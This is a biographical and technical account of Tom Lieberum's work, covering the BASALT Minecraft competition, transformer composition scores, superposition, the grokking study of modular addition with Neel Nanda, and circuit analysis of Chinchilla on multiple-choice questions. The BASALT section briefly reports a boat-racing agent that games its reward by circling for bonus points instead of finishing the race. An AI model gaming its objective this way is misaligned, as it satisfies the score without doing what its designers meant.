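# Tom Lieberum: from grokking research to interpretability at Google DeepMind

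## From physics to interpretability: studies and first work, 2016 to September 2022

Tom Lieberum is a research engineer at Google DeepMind who works on mechanistic interpretability. Lieberum studied physics in Aachen, switched to machine learning in 2019, and joined DeepMind's alignment team in September 2022. A few weeks earlier, Lieberum and Neel Nanda had published work on grokking, in which a network moves late and fairly suddenly from memorising its training examples to generalising to new ones.

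### Transformers, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its weights and internal activity. Nobody writes that computation in advance. Training adjusts the weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network's outputs are good, and the result is something like a program without comments or variable names. Researchers can test a network by scoring its answers, but two networks with the same score may compute their answers differently, and then behave differently on inputs that nobody tried.

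Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text has its own vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer adds to it through two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs process the information at each position separately, through a layer of neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way for a given input are called its activations.

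A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, the activation vector may lie further along one direction when the text is French. A circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable part of the computation, such as induction. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and now reaches "Marie" again. An early attention head has already recorded at the position of "Curie" that "Marie" came just before it. A later head matches the current token against that information, picks out "Curie" and raises its probability as the next word. The later head depends on what the earlier one wrote, and much of Lieberum's first writing on transformers is about how to measure that kind of dependence.

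### Aachen, Amsterdam and a Minecraft competition

According to their CV, Lieberum studied physics at RWTH Aachen University from October 2016 to September 2019 and twice made the dean's list for the top 5% of the year. Their bachelor's thesis applied machine learning to top tagging at the LHC, the particle collider near Geneva. Top tagging means classifying whether a spray of particles in the detector came from a decaying top quark. Lieberum then spent a year teaching themselves theoretical computer science, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) to prepare for the switch to AI, and began a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam in August 2020.

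Lieberum's master's thesis was about how an agent can combine several different kinds of observation of the same environment into one representation and use it to predict what happens next. The topic was unrelated to interpretability. The CV, which already includes the DeepMind job, lists the thesis as ongoing.

Lieberum seems to have moved into AI safety in 2021. That summer Lieberum took AGI Safety Fundamentals, Effective Altruism Cambridge's introductory course on the alignment problem. During the same summer, Lieberum also did a university project comparing reinforcement learning methods in Minecraft and entered the MineRL BASALT competition.

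The organisers of BASALT wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback. Designers who write a reward function by hand often get an agent that scores well without doing what they meant. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat-racing agent that circled forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The organisers therefore provided no reward function. Entrants got four Minecraft tasks in plain English (find a cave, make a waterfall, pen animals in a village, build a village house) and recordings of people doing them, and human contractors compared videos of the resulting agents in pairs.

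Lieberum's CV records third place and the prize for the most creative research. Both went to a team called NotYourRL, and Lieberum is a co-author of the retrospective, which describes the team's method without dividing the credit among its members. The method had two parts:

- a network that estimates the value of each action, which the team first trained to imitate the human recordings;
- a reward model, which the team trained to predict which of two short clips is the better one, and whose output was then supposed to improve the first network.

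The second part did not work. The team ran out of time to collect human judgments, so it generated preferences by rule, always ranking clips of a human above clips of the agent, the agent above random play, and later moments in an episode above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. For example, a model can learn to distinguish a human player from a clumsy agent without learning to recognise a waterfall. The team submitted only the imitation-trained network.

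NotYourRL still did well. Its average score was 0.55, against 0.67 and 0.61 for the two teams above it and −0.21 for the organisers' baseline, and it had the best result of any team on the animal pen task. The organisers thought a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three. They also gave Lieberum a smaller award for community support, for answering other participants' questions.

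### Engineer or researcher?

On 3 August 2021, Lieberum asked *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Because of recent progress, Lieberum now put the chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years at about 50%. Lieberum had been planning to do a PhD, probably on how neural networks generalise or on reinforcement learning, and then work as a research scientist at a safety-oriented organisation. But a PhD takes four or five years, and an engineer could start contributing much sooner.

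Lieberum thought the choice between engineering and research depended on personal fit and on how much one more engineer or researcher would contribute, which varied with timing. The comparison was between an additional engineer in a year and an additional researcher in five or six years, and it might change again in the last years before human-level AI. Lieberum enjoyed research more than pure engineering and suspected that the strongest applicants were better at coding, but thought practice could fix this.

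One reply suggested giving extra weight to long timelines even if they are less likely. If alignment has almost no chance when human-level AI is 15 years away, a person's work matters mostly in worlds with more time. Lieberum did not think the short-timeline world was hopeless, and was unsure which role would be more useful in it, apart from the engineer's head start. In worlds with somewhat more time, the additional researcher looked more valuable. So someone with no view either way about the short-timeline case should choose research as the safer route.

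Thirteen months later, Lieberum started at DeepMind as a research engineer, without a PhD. This was the opposite of the conclusion in the reply, although the job has involved a lot of research.

In another exchange from 2021, Lieberum responded to a commenter who had predicted that interpretability would fail because future deep learning systems would be even more opaque. Lieberum agreed that this would make the work harder, but thought it would also increase the possible gain. Lieberum therefore saw interpretability as a riskier bet, but was not convinced that its expected value was lower.

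### Unseal and the grant

From January to July 2022, Lieberum worked on interpretability tools and related research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. The main product was Unseal, a software library that Lieberum intended to help people start mechanistic interpretability research on transformers.

The core of Unseal was a set of functions for hooks. A hook is a small piece of code that a programmer attaches to one component of a network. It runs each time the computation reaches that component, and it can save the activations there or overwrite them before the computation continues. Saving them lets a researcher see what a given head or layer computed. Overwriting them allows experiments such as activation patching, in which the researcher replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures how far the output changes,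 which shows how much that component matters. Unseal also drew interactive visualisations, using Lieberum's own version of a library called PySvelte. Researchers still need tools of this sort. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads.

In the CV, Lieberum describes the grant as funding for Unseal and other research topics in mechanistic interpretability. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund made 327 payments between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of all applications.

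### How two attention heads combine

Lieberum's first technical posts were attempts to understand and then extend a mathematical description of transformers by researchers at Anthropic. The earlier of the two, *Understanding the tensor product formulation in Transformer Circuits* (24 December 2021), fills in the steps behind one formula.

If the vectors for all positions in a text form the rows of a matrix $X$, an attention head adds $A X W_V W_O$ to the residual stream. The attention pattern $A$ determines how much each position takes from each other position, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which information the head reads and how it writes that information. Because $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left, it only mixes positions, while the other two matrices multiply from the right and only change the content at each position. Tensor product notation makes this separation explicit by writing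 the head as $A \otimes (W_V W_O)$ applied to $X$, where the first factor acts on positions and the second on content. Lieberum's general lesson was that any matrix product $ABC$ can be written as $(A \otimes C) \cdot B$. After a commenter pointed out that the post defined the tensor product space too narrowly, since most of its elements are sums of simple products $v \otimes w$ and not single ones, Lieberum corrected the definition.

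*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition*, from 7 June 2022, is more ambitious. If heads in different layers never used each other's output, a transformer made only of attention heads, with $N$ layers of $H$ heads, would be no better than a single layer of $N \cdot H$ heads. In practice it is better, so later heads must be using the output of earlier ones, which reaches them through the residual stream. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much the first attends to the second, and the value is the information passed from the second to the first. An earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values, which researchers call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. The induction example above is K-composition, since the earlier head changes the later head's key at "Curie".

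How strong is the connection between two given heads? Let $A$ now stand for the matrix through which the first head writes to the residual stream, and $B$ for the matrix through which the second reads from it. Lieberum began with conditions that a composition score $C(A,B)$ ought to meet. It should be 1 if $B$ sends nothing that $A$ can write to zero (apart from zero itself), it should be 0 if $B$ sends all of it to zero, and it should rise smoothly in between. In an idealised case this formula nearly does the job:

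$$C(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\dim(\mathrm{im}(A) \cap \ker(B))}{\dim(\mathrm{im}(A))}$$

Here $\mathrm{im}(A)$ is the set of vectors that $A$ can produce, and $\ker(B)$ is the set that $B$ maps to zero. The score this formula gives changes in jumps rather than smoothly. A worse problem is that the weights of a trained network are messy decimal numbers, so $B$ will almost never map any nonzero vector to exactly zero, and practically every pair of heads scores 1. Lieberum concluded that these conditions were unsuitable for real networks.

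The second attempt uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a stretching factor (a singular value) for each pair. Two heads then compose strongly if the directions that $A$ stretches most when writing are also the ones that $B$ stretches most when reading. Anthropic had proposed the measure

$$C(A,B) = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\lVert B \rVert_F \, \lVert A \rVert_F}$$

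where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Two other researchers, Nick Turner and Jack Strand, had replaced the denominator with a tighter bound: sort both lists of singular values by size, multiply them pair by pair, and take the length of the resulting list.

For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ share the same two directions, and both stretch the first by 3 and the second by 1. Their product stretches them by 9 and 1. Anthropic's measure gives $\sqrt{82}/10$, about 0.91, even though both matrices stretch each direction by the same amount, while Turner and Strand's tighter version gives exactly 1. If $B$ instead stretches the first direction by 1 and the second by 3, the scores drop to 0.42 and 0.47. Lieberum liked the tighter version because it reaches its maximum when both matrices share the same directions in the same order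 of importance, but could not prove that this is the only realistic way to reach the maximum, and asked readers for help.

Lieberum did not invent either measure, and he warns at the start of the post that it is not very novel. The post adds the failed set of conditions, the reason they fail, and an explanation of when the existing measures are high or low. Nanda was one of two people who commented on a draft.

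### Causal understanding in GPT-3

A week later, on 14 June 2022, Hobbhahn and Lieberum published *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs*, a study of whether language models understand cause and effect. They wanted to know whether a model answers based on a question's content or its form. David Seiler contributed ideas and supervision.

Hobbhahn and Lieberum used two sets of everyday examples from BigBench, a large collection of language model tests. In one, the model is given "My car got dirty. I washed the car." and has to copy out the sentence that states the cause. Such questions also require some knowledge of the world, so they added artificial ones. In one of these, a blue ball hits a red ball, the red ball hits a green ball, and the green ball falls into a hole. The model has to name the ball that started the chain. Another version replaced the balls with nonsense words, and a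 harder one had five balls. They put the questions to four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt.

As expected, larger models did better and more examples helped. Changing the order of the sentences without changing their meaning was more informative. With no example in the prompt, this alone lowered the largest model's accuracy, most clearly on the balls and nonsense words. With examples in the same changed order, accuracy barely fell. But a model could achieve that by copying a pattern, such as "give the second colour", so Hobbhahn and Lieberum also put the examples in one order and the question in the other. The largest model's accuracy then fell by about 0.2, and in one of these mixed conditions five examples were worse than one, perhaps because the additional examples led the model to follow the form.

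With five balls, the largest model nearly always identified the first and the last but struggled with those in between. Its wrong answers were still colours, so they looked plausible. In the mixed conditions it did somewhat better on the later balls, which Hobbhahn and Lieberum said they could not really explain.

They called the results preliminary evidence that GPT-3 did not answer from content alone. They suggested, but did not test, that induction heads might be the cause, since these raise the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. They also asked readers not to take the study of 2022 models as a "gotcha", because they expected language models to solve such tasks from content eventually.

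Hobbhahn did most of this work. The original plan was for Hobbhahn to test the model from the outside and for Lieberum to investigate its internals. But only the best version of GPT-3 could solve even the simplest problems consistently, and OpenAI had not released its weights. Public models such as GPT-J performed much worse, so there was little point in searching them for the mechanism behind this ability. After some exploratory experiments, Lieberum moved to a consulting role. Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022) presented a version under the same title at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and Hobbhahn and colleagues presented it as a poster at another NeurIPS workshop, on machine learning safety.

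### The case for superposition

In August and September 2022, Lieberum argued on LessWrong for the superposition hypothesis, the idea that neural networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. He was responding to a proposal to rotate a network's activations until each new axis stood for one meaningful thing. Lieberum objected that no such rotation exists if the hypothesis is true and features are rare enough. A space with a hundred dimensions has only a hundred independent axes, and a network in superposition has more features than axes.

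Another participant expected fully trained networks to have few independent features and therefore little superposition. Lieberum answered with the example of two independent features, each present in 5% of inputs. Giving each its own neuron would be wasteful, because both are present in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. (Lieberum's comment has 0.025%, a misplaced decimal.) If they share a neuron in a suitable way, the network can represent both with one neuron and risks a mix-up in only one in 400 inputs. Among inputs where at least one of the features is present, the rate is about one in 39, which is higher but still low. So even slight pressure to use fewer neurons should favour sharing. Lieberum thought features would often overlap even less in real data, since many tend to exclude each other. For example, a word that belongs to one language usually does not belong to another.

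The other side in the discussion argued that a network cannot tell two things apart if it stores them in one place. If one neuron responds to both dog heads and car fronts, on this view, the two are the same thing to that network, and it will fail when they appear together. A general intelligence would need cleaner concepts, because it has to handle combinations it never met in training, like driving a car on the moon. Lieberum replied with a way to store two quantities in one number and still tell them apart. In his construction, one of the quantities $X$ and $Y$ is always zero, while the other takes some moderate value. The stored number is $X + \mu$ if $X is active and $Y - \mu$ if $Y$ is, where $\mu$ is a very large number. Its sign almost always reveals which quantity was stored, and undoing the shift recovers the value.

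This shows that sharing need not destroy information if the features rarely occur together. Lieberum acknowledged that it does not show that trained networks do this, and said he knew of no work that had found this exact scheme in a network of practical use. The best available evidence was indirect. Anthropic had trained language models with SoLU, an activation function that works strongly against superposition. Performance dropped, then recovered after the researchers added a normalisation step that makes superposition possible again. Lieberum counted this as some evidence that language models rely on superposition, but noted that something else might be responsible.

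Lieberum had not given up on finding the features. One could imagine an "expanded" view of a network, with one neuron for each feature. Only a few of these neurons would be active on any given input, and the computation would be much easier to follow. He doubted that anyone could build it in practice, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the number of features, and so of neurons needed, might do the same. He had in mind a smaller experiment, which he had not had time to run. He would train a tiny autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it) on artificial data, vary how rare the features are and how narrow the layer is, and use the weights to see when superposition appears.

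## The grokking work with Neel Nanda, 2022 to early 2023

Suppose a network is learning addition modulo 113. It has to add two numbers below 113 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A researcher trains it on some of the possible pairs and keeps the rest for testing. The network soon gets every training pair right, because it has memorised them, but it gets almost every test pair wrong. If the researcher keeps training it on the same pairs for many times as long, its accuracy on the test pairs rises sharply to nearly 100%.

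Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained two-layer transformers on several small tasks of this kind. The puzzle is why the network keeps changing after memorising, when there is hardly any error left to correct.

### Raising the learning rate

By February 2022, Lieberum was running grokking experiments as part of a discussion about this puzzle. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples, and the learning rate sets their size. In *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits* (2022), Quintin Pope argued that every example a circuit gets right reinforces it. A circuit that covers many examples so gets more reinforcement than one that has memorised a single example, and general circuits should gradually absorb the narrow ones.

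Rohin Shah, the first author of the BASALT retrospective, suggested a more abrupt process. He thought these tasks might have only two solutions, memorising and the true rule, with nothing in between. The errors are tiny after memorisation, so training would be slow even once it had found the rule. In that case, multiplying the learning rate by 100 when grokking begins should make the rest of grokking about 100 times faster. Shah did not think Pope's account predicted this, because in that account circuits have to combine one after another.

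Lieberum tried it on modular addition, in what the comment calls a quick-and-dirty experiment. Increasing the learning rate a hundredfold ruined the accuracy, but fivefold and tenfold increases worked. Lieberum put the start of grokking at step 300. Grokking was complete by step 2,000 at the normal rate and by step 450 at ten times that rate, so it took 150 steps instead of 1,700. Shah called this relatively strong evidence for the abrupt view.

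This interpretation did not hold up for long. Pope objected that a higher rate might speed things up whatever was happening inside the network. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase led to full test accuracy, but a tenfold increase never did. Pope also pointed out that in Lieberum's runs, performance on the training examples dropped as soon as the rate went up, then recovered together with test performance. That looks more like learning the task again in a different way than finishing a process already under way.

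Lieberum then added the training curves and noticed another problem. The network reached 100% training accuracy only at step 500, when its test accuracy was already rising. He suspected that the split had put sums such as 3 + 5 in the training set and 5 + 3 in the test set. Shah noted that test accuracy was close to 50% by then, about what a network would get if it had learned only that the order of the numbers does not matter. The real grokking probably came later, around step 1,500.

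Shah suggested a task where order matters, so Lieberum switched to S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network had to work out the result of doing one rearrangement after another. Raising the learning rate never helped on this task. On modular division, small increases worked, but so did starting with a somewhat higher rate. Five times the normal rate worked very well when used from the beginning, but it destroyed all progress if Lieberum switched to it when grokking seemed to start. Ten times the normal rate failed in both cases.

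Lieberum came to think that the first result might reflect how large a step the task tolerates throughout training, rather than anything special about the period of grokking. Shah agreed and dropped the prediction.

### Who did what

The online project that held Lieberum's runs was called "interpreting_grokking", so Lieberum was apparently already planning to look inside these networks. Nanda published the first account of what happens there in August 2022, after leaving Anthropic, and described it as "an independent research project I did". The contribution statement credits Lieberum with significant help in the early stages:

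- reproducing grokking on modular subtraction;
- discovering that it also happens in a transformer with one layer and no LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations;
- observing that the activations and weights were strongly periodic, meaning that they rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase.

Nanda led the rest, including working out the algorithm and following it through training. The later paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), divides the credit between the two in nearly the same way, but mentions modular addition and not subtraction. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda also credited Lieberum with finding that the network needs no biases, the constants that layers normally add.

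Neither statement describes how the two started working together. They were in touch by June 2022, when Nanda commented on Lieberum's draft about composition.

Lieberum's part was small but useful. A network with a single layer and no LayerNorm is much easier to analyze, and periodic activations are a strong hint that it uses sines and cosines. How the network used them was still far from obvious. Nanda told AXRP that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to find the algorithm, and another week or two to refine the explanation.

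### How the network adds

The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces a score (logit) for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$ for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

Addition modulo 113 is like turning a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by $a$ marks and then by $b$ marks leaves it at the right answer, because the dial wraps around by itself. The network does this with several dials that turn at different speeds. For a dial with frequency $k$, one mark corresponds to the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the computation goes as follows:

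1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle, for example $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$. This is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
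4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The first step is easy because the embedding is a lookup table and only has to store the values for 113 numbers. The multiplication in the second step is hard because a network mostly adds and scales. Two of the attention heads multiply the waves for $a$ and $b$, while the other two only make the waves larger. The neurons also produce approximate products.

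The same method works on an ordinary clock with 12 hours. To compute 9 + 5, take 30° per hour, so that 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The cosines are 0 and −0.866, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

$$\cos(\text{total}) = 0 \cdot (-0.866) - (-1) \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\sin(\text{total}) = (-1) \cdot (-0.866) + 0 \cdot 0.5 = 0.866$$

which is the angle 60°, or 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, which is uncomfortably close. Now add a second dial that turns 150° per hour. The right answer again scores 1, while 1 and 3 score −0.866. In total, 2 has a score of 2, its neighbours have 0, and the best wrong answers (0 and 4) have 1.

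The real network needs several frequencies for the same reason. With frequency 14 alone, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. As far as Nanda could tell, the choice is arbitrary, and it differs between training runs.

Two results support this explanation of how the network works. A sum of five cosine terms, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss (the measure of error) by only 3%.

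The strongest evidence comes from experiments that removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 from random guessing.

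The paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the network is slightly overstated, though there is little doubt about the main algorithm. The remaining 79 neurons fit the formula less well, and Nanda could not explain why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly use.

### What happens during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at each point in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the sudden jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant remain in the scores. It measures how well the network would do with the general rule alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can answer from memory and rises as the network comes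 to depend on the rule.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | falls sharply |

So the network builds most of the rule during the long period when its test performance doesn't improve. Memorisation hides the rule by adding so much noise to the scores on unseen pairs that the network does worse than random guessing. Test performance jumps when training removes the memorised part.

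Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls all weights towards zero at every step, removes the memorised solution. After the network has memorised the examples, training still favours smaller weights that give the same answers. Memorising takes more weight for each additional example but the rule does not, so with enough data the rule needs less weight overall. The network still memorises first, probably because the rule is useful only when several parts fit together, so early training does little to reinforce any one of them.

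Several of this explanation's predictions held. Less weight decay delayed grokking, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions) the networks did not grok at all. With much more training data, performance on the training and test pairs improved together. The gradual build-up also counts against the theory that the network moves randomly among solutions until it happens to reach the rule, and it fits Pope's account from February better than Shah's.

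Nanda told AXRP that the paper does not rigorously explain why the final drop is so sudden, but he offered guesses. For example, the memorised solution helps less as less of it remains, so its removal may accelerate. The boundary between the phases is also somewhat blurred, since restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup.

Most of this was already in the August post, including the algorithm, excluded loss and a measure similar to restricted loss. The paper made progress measures the main theme, at Jacob Steinhardt's suggestion, and tested the results more widely. Lawrence Chan checked them on networks with other random starting points, architectures and prime numbers, and did much of the writing, while Jess Smith ran experiments on similar variations. The paper moved to an appendix the post's more speculative idea that networks learn most circuits in sudden jumps and that smooth learning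 curves are the sum of many of these jumps.

### Reception and later tests

Nanda and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it as a spotlight. It was cited over 100 times in less than a year, and replicating it became a standard exercise for newcomers. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes the replication as an optional part of ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering. Repeating the main training run takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, according to *Grokking on modular addition*, which reports an independent set of runs with the same modulus and share of training data.

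The algorithm also appeared in simpler networks. PAIR, a research group at Google, trained an MLP without attention on addition modulo 67. In its summary, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, the group reports the same kind of periodic solution and says that grokking only happens when the training settings are just right.

In 2023, researchers at MIT found that small changes to the setup can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They called Nanda's version the clock, because it adds angles, and the other one the pizza. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead.

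There is more disagreement about why grokking happens. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives an account close to Nanda's. It studied a different task, sparse parity, where the network must tell whether the number of ones in a few relevant positions is odd or even. A small group of neurons grew quickly and came to dominate the predictions, while the others slowly shrank. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation*, instead connect grokking to how circuits are arranged in the space of possible inputs and how close they are to the training data.

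A rival explanation of grokking is the slingshot mechanism, in which sudden spikes in the loss push the network into a different region of solutions. Nanda had traced most of these spikes to a rounding error. When the loss on an example becomes very small, the computer rounds it to zero, and the example stops influencing training. With more precise numbers, the spikes went away and the network still grokked. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an online discussion, one participant still prefers the slingshot explanation and attributes grokking to the randomness in training. That seems hard to reconcile with Nanda's main run, which had no such randomness because it used all the training pairs at every step. The same participant says that grokking does not always come after memorisation, which agrees with the overlapping curves in Lieberum's first experiment.

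Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* (ICLR 2026) that language models generalise when different examples push the weights in the same direction and so produce a shared solution. Their proposal resembles Pope's hypothesis more than Nanda's explanation, which depends on weight decay and on repeating a small dataset many times. It does not contradict the account of modular addition, but it suggests that grokking may not be a good guide to how language models learn.

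In a later review of the work, Nanda said he was proud of it, mainly because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But he thought people often overrate it, because the techniques are specific to modular addition, grokking is a fragile effect that disappears with a little more or less data, and readers underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. In 2025 or later, Welch Labs made a similar point by titling its video about the network *The most complex model we actually understand*.

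## First research at DeepMind: circuits in a large language model, 2022 to early 2024

In September 2022, Lieberum joined DeepMind's alignment team as a research engineer. Lieberum's CV describes the job only as "TBD". The first published result, in July 2023, was a study of how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answers multiple-choice questions.

Rohin Shah led the alignment team and Vladimir Mikulik led its work on mechanistic interpretability, according to *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. The team hoped interpretability would help it detect misaligned reasoning, and expected this to be hard but not impossible.

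Lieberum had already written the BASALT retrospective with Shah. Nanda joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team in early 2023, shortly after AXRP interviewed him for its February episode. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda expected to be an ordinary team member but took over when the team's lead stepped down. Lieberum's first paper with János Kramár was the Chinchilla study.

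### Why multiple choice?

Until then, researchers had mostly found circuits in small models. The network that learned modular addition had a single layer, and the best-known circuit in a language model came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with an MLP and 64 attention heads, for a total of 5,120 heads to search.

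Mikulik proposed the project. Lieberum led it and ran most of the experiments, and Matthew Rahtz helped with the analysis and project management. Kramár rebuilt the team's code to handle large models. Nanda, Shah and Geoffrey Irving, who led a neighbouring team, gave advice.

The questions came from MMLU, a test with about 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Each prompt contains a question and four answers labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the right answer and then find its letter. The team studied only the second step, on six topics where Chinchilla does well.

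This step is harder for language models than it looks. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of Chinchilla, scored by either the letter or the answer text they rank highest. Random guessing gives 25%.

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model has some of the knowledge but cannot use it to choose the right letter. The team also wrote artificial questions that require no knowledge and only ask which option matches a given word. Again, only the largest model beat chance, though the smaller ones correctly limited their answers to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

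### Finding the components

The team began with logit attribution. A transformer's last vector is the sum of the outputs of its heads and MLPs, and apart from a rescaling, the step from this vector to the scores (logits) is linear. So if the scale is fixed, researchers can apply this step to each component's output separately and measure how much it raises the correct letter's score compared with the average of the four letters. This is the component's direct effect, and researchers can compute it for every component from a single run of the model. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

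Logit attribution misses components that work by influencing later ones, so the team also used activation patching. For example, they ran the model on a question whose answer is A, replaced one component's activation with its activation from a question whose answer is C, and measured how far the score for C rose. The change passes through all the later layers, so the rise measures the component's total effect.

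Replacing all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the second question, so the list contains most of what matters at the end of the circuit. The results for single components were much less clear. The two with the largest direct effects had far smaller total effects. On questions where B was correct, almost all 45 seemed to lower the score of the right answer, and the team did not know why. Later components may compensate when researchers change an earlier one, which could complicate these results.

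Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. It supplied the information that other heads needed to choose the letter.

### How the model picks the letter

The team then looked at where the 32 heads attend, and sorted most of them into four groups with blurred boundaries:

- correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer;
- single letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whichever answer is right;
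- uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters;
- amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen information that is already there.

Most single letter heads cannot find the right answer on their own, so Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the correct letter heads. These face an awkward problem. Information in a transformer only flows forward, and the label "(B)" comes before the text of answer B, so nothing about that text can be stored at its label. The heads attend to the labels anyway. If B is correct, the process seems to go like this:

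1. Head 18 in layer 24 and a few similar heads attend to the end of the correct answer's text and bring information about it to the last position in the prompt.
2. A correct letter head turns this information into a query, which means roughly "the second item".
3. The key at each label contains that label's place in the list. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends there.
4. The value at B contains the identity of the letter, which MLPs in earlier layers have written there. The head passes this on and raises the score for B.

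The evidence for the first step is preliminary, and the team did not investigate how those heads recognise the right answer text. But the model used largely the same components to answer the artificial questions, so the mechanism is not limited to MMLU.

The correct letter heads' queries and keys have 128 dimensions, most of which the team found unnecessary for this task. The team split each query into its average $q_\mu$ and a remainder $q_\delta$ that varies with the prompt, and did the same for the keys. The match between a query and a key is $(q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$, which expands into four terms. Only the product of the two remainders, $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$, carries significant information about which label is correct. The team then used singular value decomposition to find the three directions in which the remainders vary most. These directions account for about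 65–80% of the variation, and attention computed from them alone worked as well as attention computed from all 128 dimensions.

It makes sense that there are three directions, because the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and four points can span at most three dimensions around their common average. Working out what these directions mean is harder.

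### Changing the labels

The team guessed that the heads encode "Nth item in a list". If so, they should work the same way when the second answer has a different label, so the team changed the prompts and repeated the patching experiment.

Removing the introductory sentence or replacing the line breaks with other separators made no significant difference. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

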